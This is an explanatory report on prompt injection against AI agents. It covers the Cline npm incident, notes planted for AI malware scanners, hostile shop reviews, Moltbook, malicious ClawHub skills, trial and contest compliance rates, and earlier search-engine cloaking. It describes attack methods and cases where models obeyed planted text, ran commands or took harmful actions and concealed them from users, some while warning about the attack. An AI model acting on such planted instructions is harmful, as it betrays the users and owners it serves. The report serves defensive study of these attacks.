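Cline had deleted the wrong access key on 9 February, so the exposed one still worked eight days later. The intruder used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, nothing else in the package had changed. The bad version was current for about eight hours and did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

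The damage was small compared with what the intruder could have done with the same key, such as publishing a program that stole passwords. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, by the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads of the package. The advisory rates the severity as low, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the overall impact as low. OpenClaw is a legitimate agent, but the package installed it without asking users.

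Nobody has publicly proved that a planted instruction began the attack. The issue-sorting agent had no publishing credentials, but it shared stored files with the nightly job, whose credentials could also publish the main product. Khan found signs of tampering in those files and calls the agent "the most obvious path", but says the intruder's starting point is unclear. Cline's post-mortem of 5 March, which skybrian (2026) quotes, also traces events to the workflow that Cline added on 21 December. When Khan tested a copy of the project, the agent carried out the planted command in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were.

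If the attacker got in through the agent, this is probably the best-documented case of planted text leading to harm outside a test. Most of the people affected would never have seen the issue that contained the text. Cline made the harm worse through ordinary failures, leaving the report unanswered for more than five weeks and then revoking the wrong key. StepSecurity noticed that the release also lacked the record of origin that Cline's normal releases carry, so software that checked for this record could have rejected it.

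### Notes addressed to security scanners

Some people who publish harmful code include messages for AI systems that might inspect it. In December 2025 the company Koi Security described an npm package that posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and collected secrets from the computers of people who installed it. The code also contained a sentence, unused by the program, that was addressed to AI readers and described the package as legitimate and tested.

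People had downloaded the package more than 17,000 times since February 2024, but those downloads can't be attributed to the note. Koi did not show that the note had affected any scanner's verdict, and an open-source security group had flagged an early version as malicious in the month it appeared. The package stayed available because the registry did not act on the warning. Earlier, in June 2025, Check Point Research found a malware sample with a similar message to AI analysts. The message did not mislead the two OpenAI models that Check Point tried.

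Such a note can matter even if a scanner of this kind can't run commands or send messages. If a registry relies on the scanner's verdict, one wrong answer can put a package on thousands of computers. The reviewer of the "military glasses" advertisement was in the same position.

Attackers can also try to keep a scanner from seeing the suspicious part. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, reported this in October 2026 in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, after analyzing 35,878 add-ons for AI agents. Hiding has an advantage over trying to persuade the scanner that the content is harmless, because an attempt at persuasion gives an alert scanner a reason to look harder.

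### Reviews that shop chatbots repeat

Customers read a shop chatbot's answers as they arrive, but the shop's owner doesn't, and the software that collects text for the chatbot often runs on a schedule. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that small sites use to add such chatbots. They identified 10,417 sites with one of the plugins in Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and 17,474 in the April 2025 snapshot. Only 125 of 200 sites checked from the earlier list had a working chatbot, so the totals overstate the number in use.

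Fifteen of the 17 plugins took in third-party text, such as reviews, along with the site's own text and did not distinguish between the two. To see whether this happened on live sites without planting any text, the researchers chose 100 online shops that used the most common plugin. Thirty-six of them showed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about particular complaints, and 13 gave details that came from the reviews.

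The paper's summary reports this as about 13% of e-commerce websites, but the sample covers only shops with one particular plugin and a working chatbot. Even for those shops, sampling error alone means the share could range from roughly 8% to 21%. The share among shops that show reviews, 13 out of 36, may be more relevant because an attacker would choose such a shop. The researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and some chatbots refused to discuss customers, so the true share is probably higher.

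Kaya's team then built a copy of a shop chatbot to test what a hostile review could do. They filled it with product pages from Nalgene, which sells water bottles, and added a comment instructing the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. A simulated customer asked an innocent question about the product. The team tried 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ten times in each configuration.

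Success depended heavily on how the software presented the review to the model. Model providers let developers label each part of the context as, for example, the developer's instructions, the user's message or tool output, and they train models to give tool output the least authority. Yet seven of the 15 plugins labelled text from the site as the developer's instructions, and only one labelled it as tool output.

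| How the software inserted the retrieved text | Success with basic developer instructions | Success with stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the developer's instructions | About 40% | About 35% |
| Labelled as tool output | About 13% | About 6% |

Results varied widely between models. When the review was added to the end of basic instructions, six models never complied and three complied in all ten runs. The vulnerable models were mostly the larger and newer ones, which the researchers attributed to their greater skill at following instructions in that position. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The plugins' mistake would still give a review more authority than it should have, whichever model the shop used.

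If the café's wholesaler had a chatbot of this kind, the request for a banana bread recipe could affect its answers to every customer who asked about flour. The wholesaler would have trouble finding the cause, since the administration pages of most affected plugins show the chatbot's answers but not the text it retrieved. Chatbots can also increasingly use tools to do more than answer questions. In April 2025, two months after the most common plugin introduced tools, the researchers found 144 chatbots using them, and 42 of them had tools that the sites' own developers had defined for jobs such as tracking orders.

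The team told the makers of two plugins about the danger from reviews, and neither had fixed it when the paper appeared. The researchers also built a program that finds the parts of a page written by users, so that a plugin can leave them out. On ten real shops it located them correctly with one false alarm, and it cost about five cents a page. Leaving out reviews prevents them from misleading a chatbot, but it also means the chatbot can't tell customers what other people thought of a product.

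### Moltbook and ordinary feeds

Agents visited Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, to read strangers' posts. Most of its members ran on OpenClaw, which can give an agent access to its owner's files, messages and accounts. To join, an agent installed instructions to return every few hours, fetch a file from Moltbook and follow the directions in it. The forum's operator could therefore give new orders to every member at once, and anyone able to post could write text for them to read.

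Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Norway's Simula Research Laboratory collected 19,802 posts from the forum's first days and counted 506 prompt injection attempts, or 2.6%. That is about 3,000 times the rate of affected pages in Common Crawl, although the two counts used different definitions. A high rate is unsurprising on a site where agents are the audience, and people could also post while pretending to be agents. The figure measures how often a member would have encountered such text, but not how many obeyed it.

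Moderation alone would not have protected the agents. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let outsiders read and change Moltbook's data, including the access keys of about 1.5 million registered agents. An intruder could have added instructions to a post that an agent's owner had already read and considered safe.

Few published findings cover agents that read news feeds, in formats such as RSS and Atom, or threat feeds, which list new attacks and suspicious addresses for security teams. Common Crawl uses RSS and Atom feeds to discover pages, but Khodayari and colleagues don't report how much planted text the feeds themselves contain. Their closest measurement is of files that serve a whole site, such as sitemaps, which list its pages for search engines. They found 284 instances of planted text in these files, on 13 sites.

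Feeds may well carry the same risk as pages. A feed delivers each new item to every subscriber, often as just a title and summary, without the page structure that made models in the survey less compliant. Some feeds combine items from many sites or list readers' comments, so a feed from a trusted address can again contain text written by strangers. Threat feeds pose an extra difficulty because an honest report of an attack may have to quote the attacker's text.

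The harm a planted feed item could do depends on the agent that reads it. An agent that summarises the news can mislead its reader. One that acts on security alerts may be able to block an address or disconnect a computer, so a planted item could cause an outage without stealing anything. This is an inference from what such agents can do, and there seems to be no documented attack through an ordinary feed so far.

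### Add-ons that agents install

A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a task. It consists mainly of written instructions, sometimes with program code. OpenClaw's users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, attackers arrived almost as soon as it opened. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of those to the largest early campaign, which it named ClawHavoc at the start of February 2026. Typically, a malicious skill's documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords and other data.

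Skills differ from the other kinds of planted text because the agent is supposed to follow them. Even a model that ignored every order in web pages and reviews would still obey a skill its owner had installed. According to Lakera, an AI security company, skills also ran with the user's full privileges on the computer and without any containment. Lakera audited 4,310 skills and tied 44 to ClawHavoc, which together had been downloaded more than 12,559 times. It is unclear how many of those downloads led to an infection, since a person or agent still had to install the second program.

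ClawHub responded by screening new skills with VirusTotal, and Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes further checks for suspicious code and signs of prompt injection. Tencent still found in April that new malicious skills were replacing the ones ClawHub removed. Unit 42, which studied the registry from February to May, found that a server behind the early campaigns was still in use more than three months after researchers had exposed it. It also found newer skills, missed by some malware detectors, that used the agent itself to carry out financial schemes. In June, ClawHub added a scanner from NVIDIA.

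In September 2026 Andrews's company, Signals Corps, scanned 81,535 ClawHub skills, after the registry had started to block releases it judged malicious. Scans of a screened catalogue can't measure how many malicious skills people submit, only how many remain after the obvious ones are blocked. The results also depend on the scanner used. IT Brief UK reported on results that OpenClaw released from scans of 67,453 skills. All three of OpenClaw's scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69%, and no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

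The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. A skill that can read email and run commands is risky even if its author is honest, while a malicious skill may appear to have limited capabilities. A percentage of "dangerous" skills is therefore hard to interpret unless the scanner's owner explains what the scanner counts as dangerous.

Attackers have also learned to pass the checks made when a skill is published. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had published harmless copies of popular skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, though that figure could include downloads from before the code was added.

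The security firm AIR tested the screening with a harmless fake skill. It passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). In November, AIR reported a real campaign in which fake "improved" skills for coding agents install a Windows trojan. AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malicious files, most of them copies of other repositories (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan*). One skill directory still listed a malicious skill that had passed three security audits. AIR has an interest in showing that rival scanners fail, but its findings fit the poor agreement in OpenClaw's own data.

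### Who can post, who checks and what the agent can do

| Place | Who can post | Who checks before an agent reads it | What the agent can usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | On most public projects, anyone with an account | Usually nobody | Label and comment, but in careless set-ups also run commands or reach credentials |
| Shop reviews | Customers, and on some sites anyone | The shop, if it moderates reviews | Answer customers, and sometimes search the web or look up orders |
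| Forums and feeds | Members, or whoever supplies the feed's items | Moderators or editors, often only after publication | Anything from writing a summary to using its owner's files and accounts |
| ClawHub skills | Almost anyone with an account | Automated scanners | Whatever the agent that installs the skill can do |

Skills are checked the most and have the most power. A human or agent also has to choose them, which gives the registry time to act. GitHub issues give defenders much less time, because an agent may start work as soon as an issue appears, before anyone has read it. Shop chatbots have had the least power of the four, so hostile reviews have mostly just spoiled answers, but new tools are giving these chatbots more power.

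Limiting an agent's power interferes with its work less in some of these places than in others. Khan recommended limiting Cline's agent to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed. An agent can sort bug reports without being able to run commands, and a chatbot can describe a bottle without being able to message the shop's staff. Skills are harder to restrict in this way because people install most of them so that their agent can do something new.

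## How often agents obey planted instructions

Language models rarely obey the instructions that people have planted on the web. In the largest published trial of such instructions, models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Researchers' own attacks succeed much more often against small or older models, but less than 1% of the time against some of the newest ones. Nearly all of these figures come from laboratory tests in which a model reads the text once, so they are a poor guide to how an agent will behave if it reads the same page repeatedly.

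### A hundred real texts and thirteen models

Khodayari and colleagues took the texts for this trial from their own survey. They removed duplicates, so a line copied to many servers counted only once, then drew 100 texts at random and chose one page for each. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page, and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

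Eleven of the thirteen models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and were grouped by size. The small ones had at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, were closed, and their makers don't publish their sizes.

| Model class | Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
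| Small | 3 | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium | 5 | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large | 3 | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed | 2 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

Small models account for 50 of the 81 successes. They are also cheap to run, which makes them attractive for agents that read thousands of pages a day. The 0.6% rate for closed models is based on five successes, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.5%.

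The models had no tools in this trial, so the worst result was a spoiled summary. The team did not test whether a model that obeyed a planted instruction in its answer would also have obeyed one to send an email or place an order.

### Why plain text raises compliance

The format of the page affected how often agents obeyed about as much as the choice of model did. In the table below, a rendered snapshot is an outline of the page that software makes after loading it in a browser.

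| Format | Obeyed | Gave no usable answer | Obeyed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Most planted text is hidden in ways that show up in the page's code. A model that reads the code can detect that a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be invisible, which suggests that the sentence isn't meant for the page's visitors. If the model receives only the page's plain text, the hidden instruction looks like any other sentence.

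The published figures imply that all five successes against the two closed models came from plain text. They therefore obeyed in 5 of 200 plain-text runs (2.5%) and in none of the other 600. For an agent that strips pages to plain text, 2.5% is a better estimate than the 0.6% average across all runs.

Even the plain-text rates probably understate how often models obey instructions that reach them. Conversion to plain text usually discards page comments, and any of the hundred texts that came from HTTP headers could reach the models only in the raw response. The trial counted runs in which the model never received the instruction as if the model had resisted it.

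### Long pages and failed runs

The code of a web page can be many times longer than its visible text, and some pages were too long for some models to produce a usable answer. These failed runs counted as cases in which the model did not obey, so the low rate for page code and raw responses is partly due to failures rather than resistance to the instructions.

Failed runs seem to explain only a small part of the difference. Leaving them out raises the rate for page code from 1.1% to 1.4% and the rate for raw responses from 0.2% to 0.3%, so plain text still has the highest rate by a wide margin. This correction assumes that the instructions on the longest pages were of ordinary strength, which nobody has checked. A failed run is also a problem in itself for an unattended agent, because the café owner's report would not arrive.

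*INFUSE* (2026), a collection of purpose-built attacks on agents, reports that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time. However, a spending limit had cut the model's runs short, and the paper warns against reading the figure as evidence of robustness. A planted instruction can also make a model do its own task worse even when the model refuses to follow it. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 8.4% of the time, but the share of its own tasks that it completed well fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present.

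### Models that noticed and obeyed anyway

In six of the 5,200 runs, the model recognised the planted instruction as an attack but followed it anyway. For example, it switched to German as instructed, or returned the requested output along with a warning about the page.

A model can warn about a planted instruction and still obey it, because it produces both the warning and the answer as text, one token after another, and nothing in its design makes the first prevent the second. Models usually refused the instructions they noticed. They pointed one out in 838 runs and obeyed in only six of those. Software that treated a warning as proof that the agent was safe would still have been wrong in those six runs.

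A normal-looking report from an agent is also weak evidence that the page it read was clean. In about 70% of runs, the model neither obeyed nor mentioned the planted text.

### Tests on assistants in ordinary use

In October 2026, Signals Corps tested a complete coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, against a server that sent planted instructions in its headers. Andrews reports that the company ran the agent with three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). Everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, brought the headers into the model's context. None of the models acted on the instructions by default, but they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

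Signals Corps ran each scenario only once per model and prompt, according to *Шутки кончились, пошли эксплойты*, a Russian news report on the tests (Antipov, 2026). With nine runs, the true rate could be between about 40% and 97%. The difference from the default behaviour is still hard to explain by chance.

In those seven runs, the user had told the model to take directions from the site, so the model wasn't simply failing. But someone who writes such a prompt is thinking of the site's sensible directions, not everything the server might send. The café owner could easily tell the agent to follow the wholesaler's ordering instructions. If the agent runs unattended, that instruction stays in force for months and covers whatever later appears on the page.

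Adrian Saxton (2026) describes a smaller test in *Hidden prompts in web content*, using a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, most of them hidden. Among them were instructions to run a command, email configuration files to an outsider and say that a £52 subscription was free. Converting the page to text removed two, so four reached the models. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. In all three cases, the model gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did nothing else.

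Saxton ran the test on 15 September on a home system and checked afterwards for new files, tasks, emails and agents. Four texts were each read three times, giving twelve chances to obey. If the risk of obeying had been 15% each time, and the readings had been independent, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance that none of the twelve led to obedience. The result shows that a capable agent can handle such a page well, but it doesn't put a useful upper limit on how often agents obey. Saxton doesn't rely on it, writing that a refusal the model chooses "is a behaviour, not a control".

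Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* covered more products with a single page. One of the twelve obeyed the page's hidden instruction and three warned the user. ChatGPT never fetched the page, so it can't be counted as having resisted the instruction. The page also contained an unfavourable claim that the testers had made up. Gemini ignored the hidden instruction but repeated the claim as fact, while Claude repeated it and marked it as unverified. A test that measured only obedience would have counted both responses as successes.

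### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

People who attack agents can adjust their text until it works. The largest public record of this comes from a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. A participant could write one passage in an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

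Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, it was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email and shopping functions, 3.1% for agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% for coding agents.

These percentages count every failed attempt, so they understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Participants eventually found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The percentages are also lower because an attack had to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those were also concealed. Concealment matters much less when nobody is monitoring the agent, so 16% is arguably the better figure in that case.

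In other respects the contest favoured the attackers. Unlike someone who plants text on a public page, they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of what happens on the web.

### What newer models do

Figures from 2025 are out of date. Andrews still quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome from that year, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the product's protections and 11.2% with them. The models Anthropic released in 2026 resist attacks far better, according to their system cards, which are long reports Anthropic publishes on each model's abilities and risks.

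The biggest improvement came in April with Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the prompt injection section of its card, gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed close to zero even when the attacker had 100 attempts.

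In a June system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same card, gives a success rate of 0.41% against coding agents for attacks that adapt to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. A review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that resistance to indirect prompt injection has improved again.

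Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, although an outside company supplied the benchmark. Models may also score well partly because they were trained on similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their models, to help make the models more robust. The developer Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it trained Beam partly on prompt injection scenarios from Gray Swan. Such training is sensible and probably helps against real attacks too, but scores on similar attacks may overstate how well a model would handle new ones.

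### Why found text does so much worse

The rates in different studies are hard to line up, because each study used its own tasks and its own definition of success.

| Study | Planted text | A more resistant model | A less resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 100 texts found on the web | 0.6% (closed models) | 4.2% (small models) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Contest entries | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
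| *INFUSE* | Purpose-built | 8.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 41.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview) |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Purpose-built | 10.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 89.7% (Qwen2.5 7B) |

The similar percentages in the first two rows are misleading because success was defined differently in each. In the contest, the agent had to take a harmful action and usually conceal it, whereas in the trial of found text it could be enough for the agent to produce a list of random numbers.

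*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 trials of attacks on models that write compliance documents, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 85.5% of the time. The same model was one of the three small ones in the trial of found text. Even if it had produced all 50 successes in that group, its rate would have been 50 in 400, or 12.5%. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the planted text probably explains much of it.

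Most of the found text tells agents to ignore earlier instructions, a standard command that developers have had years to train models against. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed plain override commands 0% of the time, although 10.7% of all attacks on it succeeded. Planted false statements worked best. They give the model no order to refuse, and they may look like exactly the information the user wanted. The trial of found text relied on phrase searches, which would seldom turn up such statements, so its 1.6% average doesn't measure how often they work.

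Instructions found on the open web also tend to have nothing to do with the agent's task, so they stand out, as a request for random numbers does in the middle of a page about flour. The contest's organisers instead chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an urgent email as read while sorting the inbox. Text on the open web can fit the task just as closely, as with the licence fee in Zscaler's fake documentation, so the important difference is how well the text fits the agent's task, not where it was found.

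Another benchmark, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), reports success on the first attempt separately from success after the attacker has revised the text, and counts an attack as successful if any attempt works. A blogger who leaves a line for crawlers hardly ever learns whether one obeyed, so the line stays as first written. Revision is becoming easier because AI models can do it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), models that were better at hacking in general also wrote more effective attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

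### A year of daily readings

Suppose that the café's agent meets the same planted line every morning, with the 0.6% chance of obeying measured for closed models. If the readings were independent, the chance that it would obey at least once in a year would be

1 − 0.994³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.89,

or about 89%. For an agent that strips its pages to plain text, the 2.5% rate would bring this to more than 99.9%.

The calculation is correct, but the assumption behind it is almost certainly wrong. The 0.6% is an average over 100 texts, and the five successes came from at most five of them, so at least 95 never worked on either closed model in any format. The café's agent reads the same text every morning, and that text is probably one of the many that fail.

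Repeated trials also suggest that success depends on the particular instruction and model, not only on chance. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful contest entries on the models those entries had beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, the entries succeeded again at least half the time, although only a small share of all attempts on those models had worked. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the reruns would have succeeded about as rarely. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) put a customer's note containing an instruction into the error messages that an agent had to sort. One of the three open models tested acted on the instruction in 156 of 165 runs.

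Suppose instead that one text in 100 works 60% of the time and the other 99 never work. The average is still 0.6% per reading, but the chance that the café's agent obeys at least once in a year is now only about 1%, because the page has only a 1% chance of containing the text that works. If it does contain that text, the agent has a 60% chance of obeying on the first morning and a 99% chance of obeying within five days.

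The true figure for a fixed page and a fixed model is probably much nearer 1% than 89%, but the published trial can't settle it. The trial ran each text only eight times on closed models, once for each combination of model and format, so a text that works once in a thousand readings would almost certainly have looked harmless. If every text had that chance of working and the readings were independent, a daily reader would have about a 31% chance of obeying at least once in a year.

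It is better to assume that encounters are independent when an agent keeps meeting new texts. At the rate in Common Crawl, an agent that fetches 20,000 random pages a day would meet planted text about 60 times a year. If it has a 0.6% chance of obeying each time, its chance of obeying at least once in a year is about 30%. Reading many different pages is therefore riskier than rereading the same ones, as long as the pages and the model stay the same.

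### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have followed complete unattended agents over weeks while they read pages with planted text. Khodayari's team tested one step that such agents share, reading a page, and says it did not test agents from end to end. Developers' standing instructions, tools and filters could make the real rates higher or lower than those measured. Saxton imitated a scheduled job but ran the test only once.

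*Prompt Injection Experiment* is the nearest thing to a field test. It left instructions in the source code of live pages for eleven days in April 2026. Each instruction asked any visiting agent to contact an address and supply both a code identifying the instruction and the agent's name. The address received 48 requests from outside. Eleven included only the code, one included only a name, and none included both. The eleven could easily have come from ordinary crawlers, which follow any address they find without interpreting the text around it. The experiment also couldn't count agents that read the pages and ignored the instructions, so it can't provide a compliance rate.

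The large trials also did not test the effects of memory, because they all ended after one task. They used mostly English text, so it is unclear how models respond to the same requests in other languages. The trial of real web text included none of the leading models released since the summer of 2026, so nobody has published how often current agents obey planted instructions in the kind of text they are most likely to encounter.

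The companies that run scheduled agents could best fill these gaps, because their records could show what each agent read and what it did next. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published how often their agents obey planted instructions during scheduled tasks.

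## What search spam and poisoned crawls showed earlier

People wrote text for machines to read long before language models existed. Search engines crawl the same pages repeatedly and rank what they find, so anyone who could deceive the crawler could reach the people who trusted the rankings. An instruction planted for an unattended agent works the same way. Its author publishes text, waits for a program to return on its schedule, and reaches a person through that program. Researchers have measured how common such deception was in search and how well the countermeasures worked.

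### Hidden words, false links and double pages

Early search engines judged a page largely by its words, so some site owners filled their pages with popular search terms in the same colour as the background. Visitors couldn't see this text, but crawlers still read it. Search engines also began to treat links from other sites as a sign of quality. Spammers then built link farms, groups of sites that exist mainly to link to one another, and posted links in the comments on other people's blogs.

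The third technique was cloaking. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term back to at least 1999 and quotes a trade journalist who wrote in 2000 that every major performance-based SEO firm the journalist knew of used it. A cloaked site identified a crawler by the name it announced or by its network address, and gave it a page full of search terms. A person who clicked the search result got a scam or an unrelated shop. Someone who cloaks a planted instruction does the reverse, giving the harmless page to people and the hostile one to machines.

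Researchers can detect cloaking by fetching a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, but many legitimate pages also change between visits. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison therefore used a filter to pick out suspicious differences, then a classifier to identify which were deceptive.

Search engines also published rules and punished sites that broke them. Google prohibits cloaking intended to manipulate rankings, and may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. It finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers.

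### How common cloaking was in 2011

*Cloak and Dagger* describes a program that collected the top 100 results for popular and drug-related searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing. It gathered more than 47 million results between 1 March and 1 August 2011. The program fetched each page while posing as a person who had clicked on the search result, as Google's crawler, and as a person who had arrived some other way. It then compared the wording and structure of the copies. The table gives the average share of cloaked results in roughly the first two months.

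| Search engine | Popular searches | Drug-related searches |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.11% | 9.4% |
| Yahoo | 0.84% | 7.7% |
| Bing | 0.25% | 4.0% |

Popular searches change by the hour, which gave spammers little time to push a page up the rankings, while drug searches stay the same for years. Even among drug searches, the rate on Google was uneven, at 7% for the median search term and 61% for the worst. The published counts of planted instructions cover the web in general, so they could miss a similar concentration around particular searches, such as those for a fix to a software error.

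The researchers checked 317 of the Google results that their program had labelled as cloaked and found that 29 were harmless, although those sites did send crawlers different content.

Cloaked pages lasted longer than their search rankings. Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for popular searches dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results, but more than 80% of the cloaked pages were still cloaking a week later. Losing its ranking makes a page harder to find but doesn't protect an agent that has already saved the page's address.

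### Hacked sites that led to pharmacies

Some spammers broke into reputable sites instead of building their own. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin describe the method in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011). The altered site showed crawlers extra links and sent people who arrived from a drug search to an online pharmacy. Anyone who typed in the address, including the site's owner, saw the usual page.

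For most of the period from April 2010 to February 2011, the researchers ran 218 drug-related Google searches every day and recorded the top 64 results. About a third of the results were on more than 7,000 infected hosts. The median infection lasted 46 days, and 16% of the infected sites stayed infected throughout the study. Infections lasted longest on university sites and others with a high reputation.

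These figures apply only to drug searches. The team started with a search known to return many infected sites and took further search terms from the pages it led to. They compared the results with those for a list of 9,000 prescription drugs and judged their coverage adequate.

Another 30% of the distinct addresses in the first six months led to blogs and forums where spammers had posted advertisements. The researchers thought many of these posts were meant to raise other sites' rankings, not to be read by people. Strangers were already writing in comment sections for a machine to read, as the reviewer on the wholesaler's page does with the banana bread request.

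The same researchers continued the work until September 2013. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) reports that the share of results that redirected visitors rose from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the 1.6 million results the researchers analysed.

Google's countermeasures had little lasting effect. In February 2011 it changed its ranking method to demote low-quality pages, and the share of redirecting results fell by 2.3 percentage points, but between April and June the share rose by 15.5 points. From October 2011 Google gradually stopped telling sites which search had brought a visitor. Infected sites had been using this information to decide whom to redirect. Redirects kept increasing, and Google had announced the change well in advance to help honest sites, which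 also gave attackers time to prepare.

Redirects finally declined in 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had begun to withhold the same information by default. Leontiadis and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but don't claim to have proved it. Their crawler also missed some newer methods, and Google's limits on automated searches forced them to use fewer search terms from late 2011. The median time website owners took to clean up an infection fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013, but the number of infections grew considerably.

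Training models to refuse familiar commands may work at first, until attackers adapt as search spammers did. But spammers could check their rankings every day and adjust, which most people who plant instructions cannot do.

### Demotion, warning labels and seized addresses

In *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues examined what happened when search engines and brand owners tried to stop search spam that advertised counterfeit luxury goods. They collected Google's top 100 results every day from November 2013 to July 2014, using 100 search terms for each of 16 brands or product types. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which led through about 27,000 intermediate sites to 7,484 shops. For the five worst-affected brands, between 31% and 42% of the results were poisoned at the peak.

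A classifier traced 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. The researchers trained it on pages they had sorted by hand, and it assigned 87% of the pages held back for testing to the right campaign. They also checked its results against evidence such as shared control servers and payment arrangements.

The researchers placed test orders at intervals, stopping before payment, to see whether countermeasures reduced sales. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the gap between two numbers gave an upper limit on the orders placed in between. Orders generally rose and fell with a campaign's visibility on Google. One large campaign's orders slowed soon after most of its pages disappeared from the top 100 results. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages, warning labels had put customers off, or the spammers had stopped promoting them.

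Google labelled only 2.5% of the poisoned results as hacked, partly because it put the label on a site's home page and not on the inner pages that spammers used. Labelling those inner pages too would have increased the number of labelled results by about half. Where the researchers could measure the delay, the label took an average of 13 to 32 days to appear.

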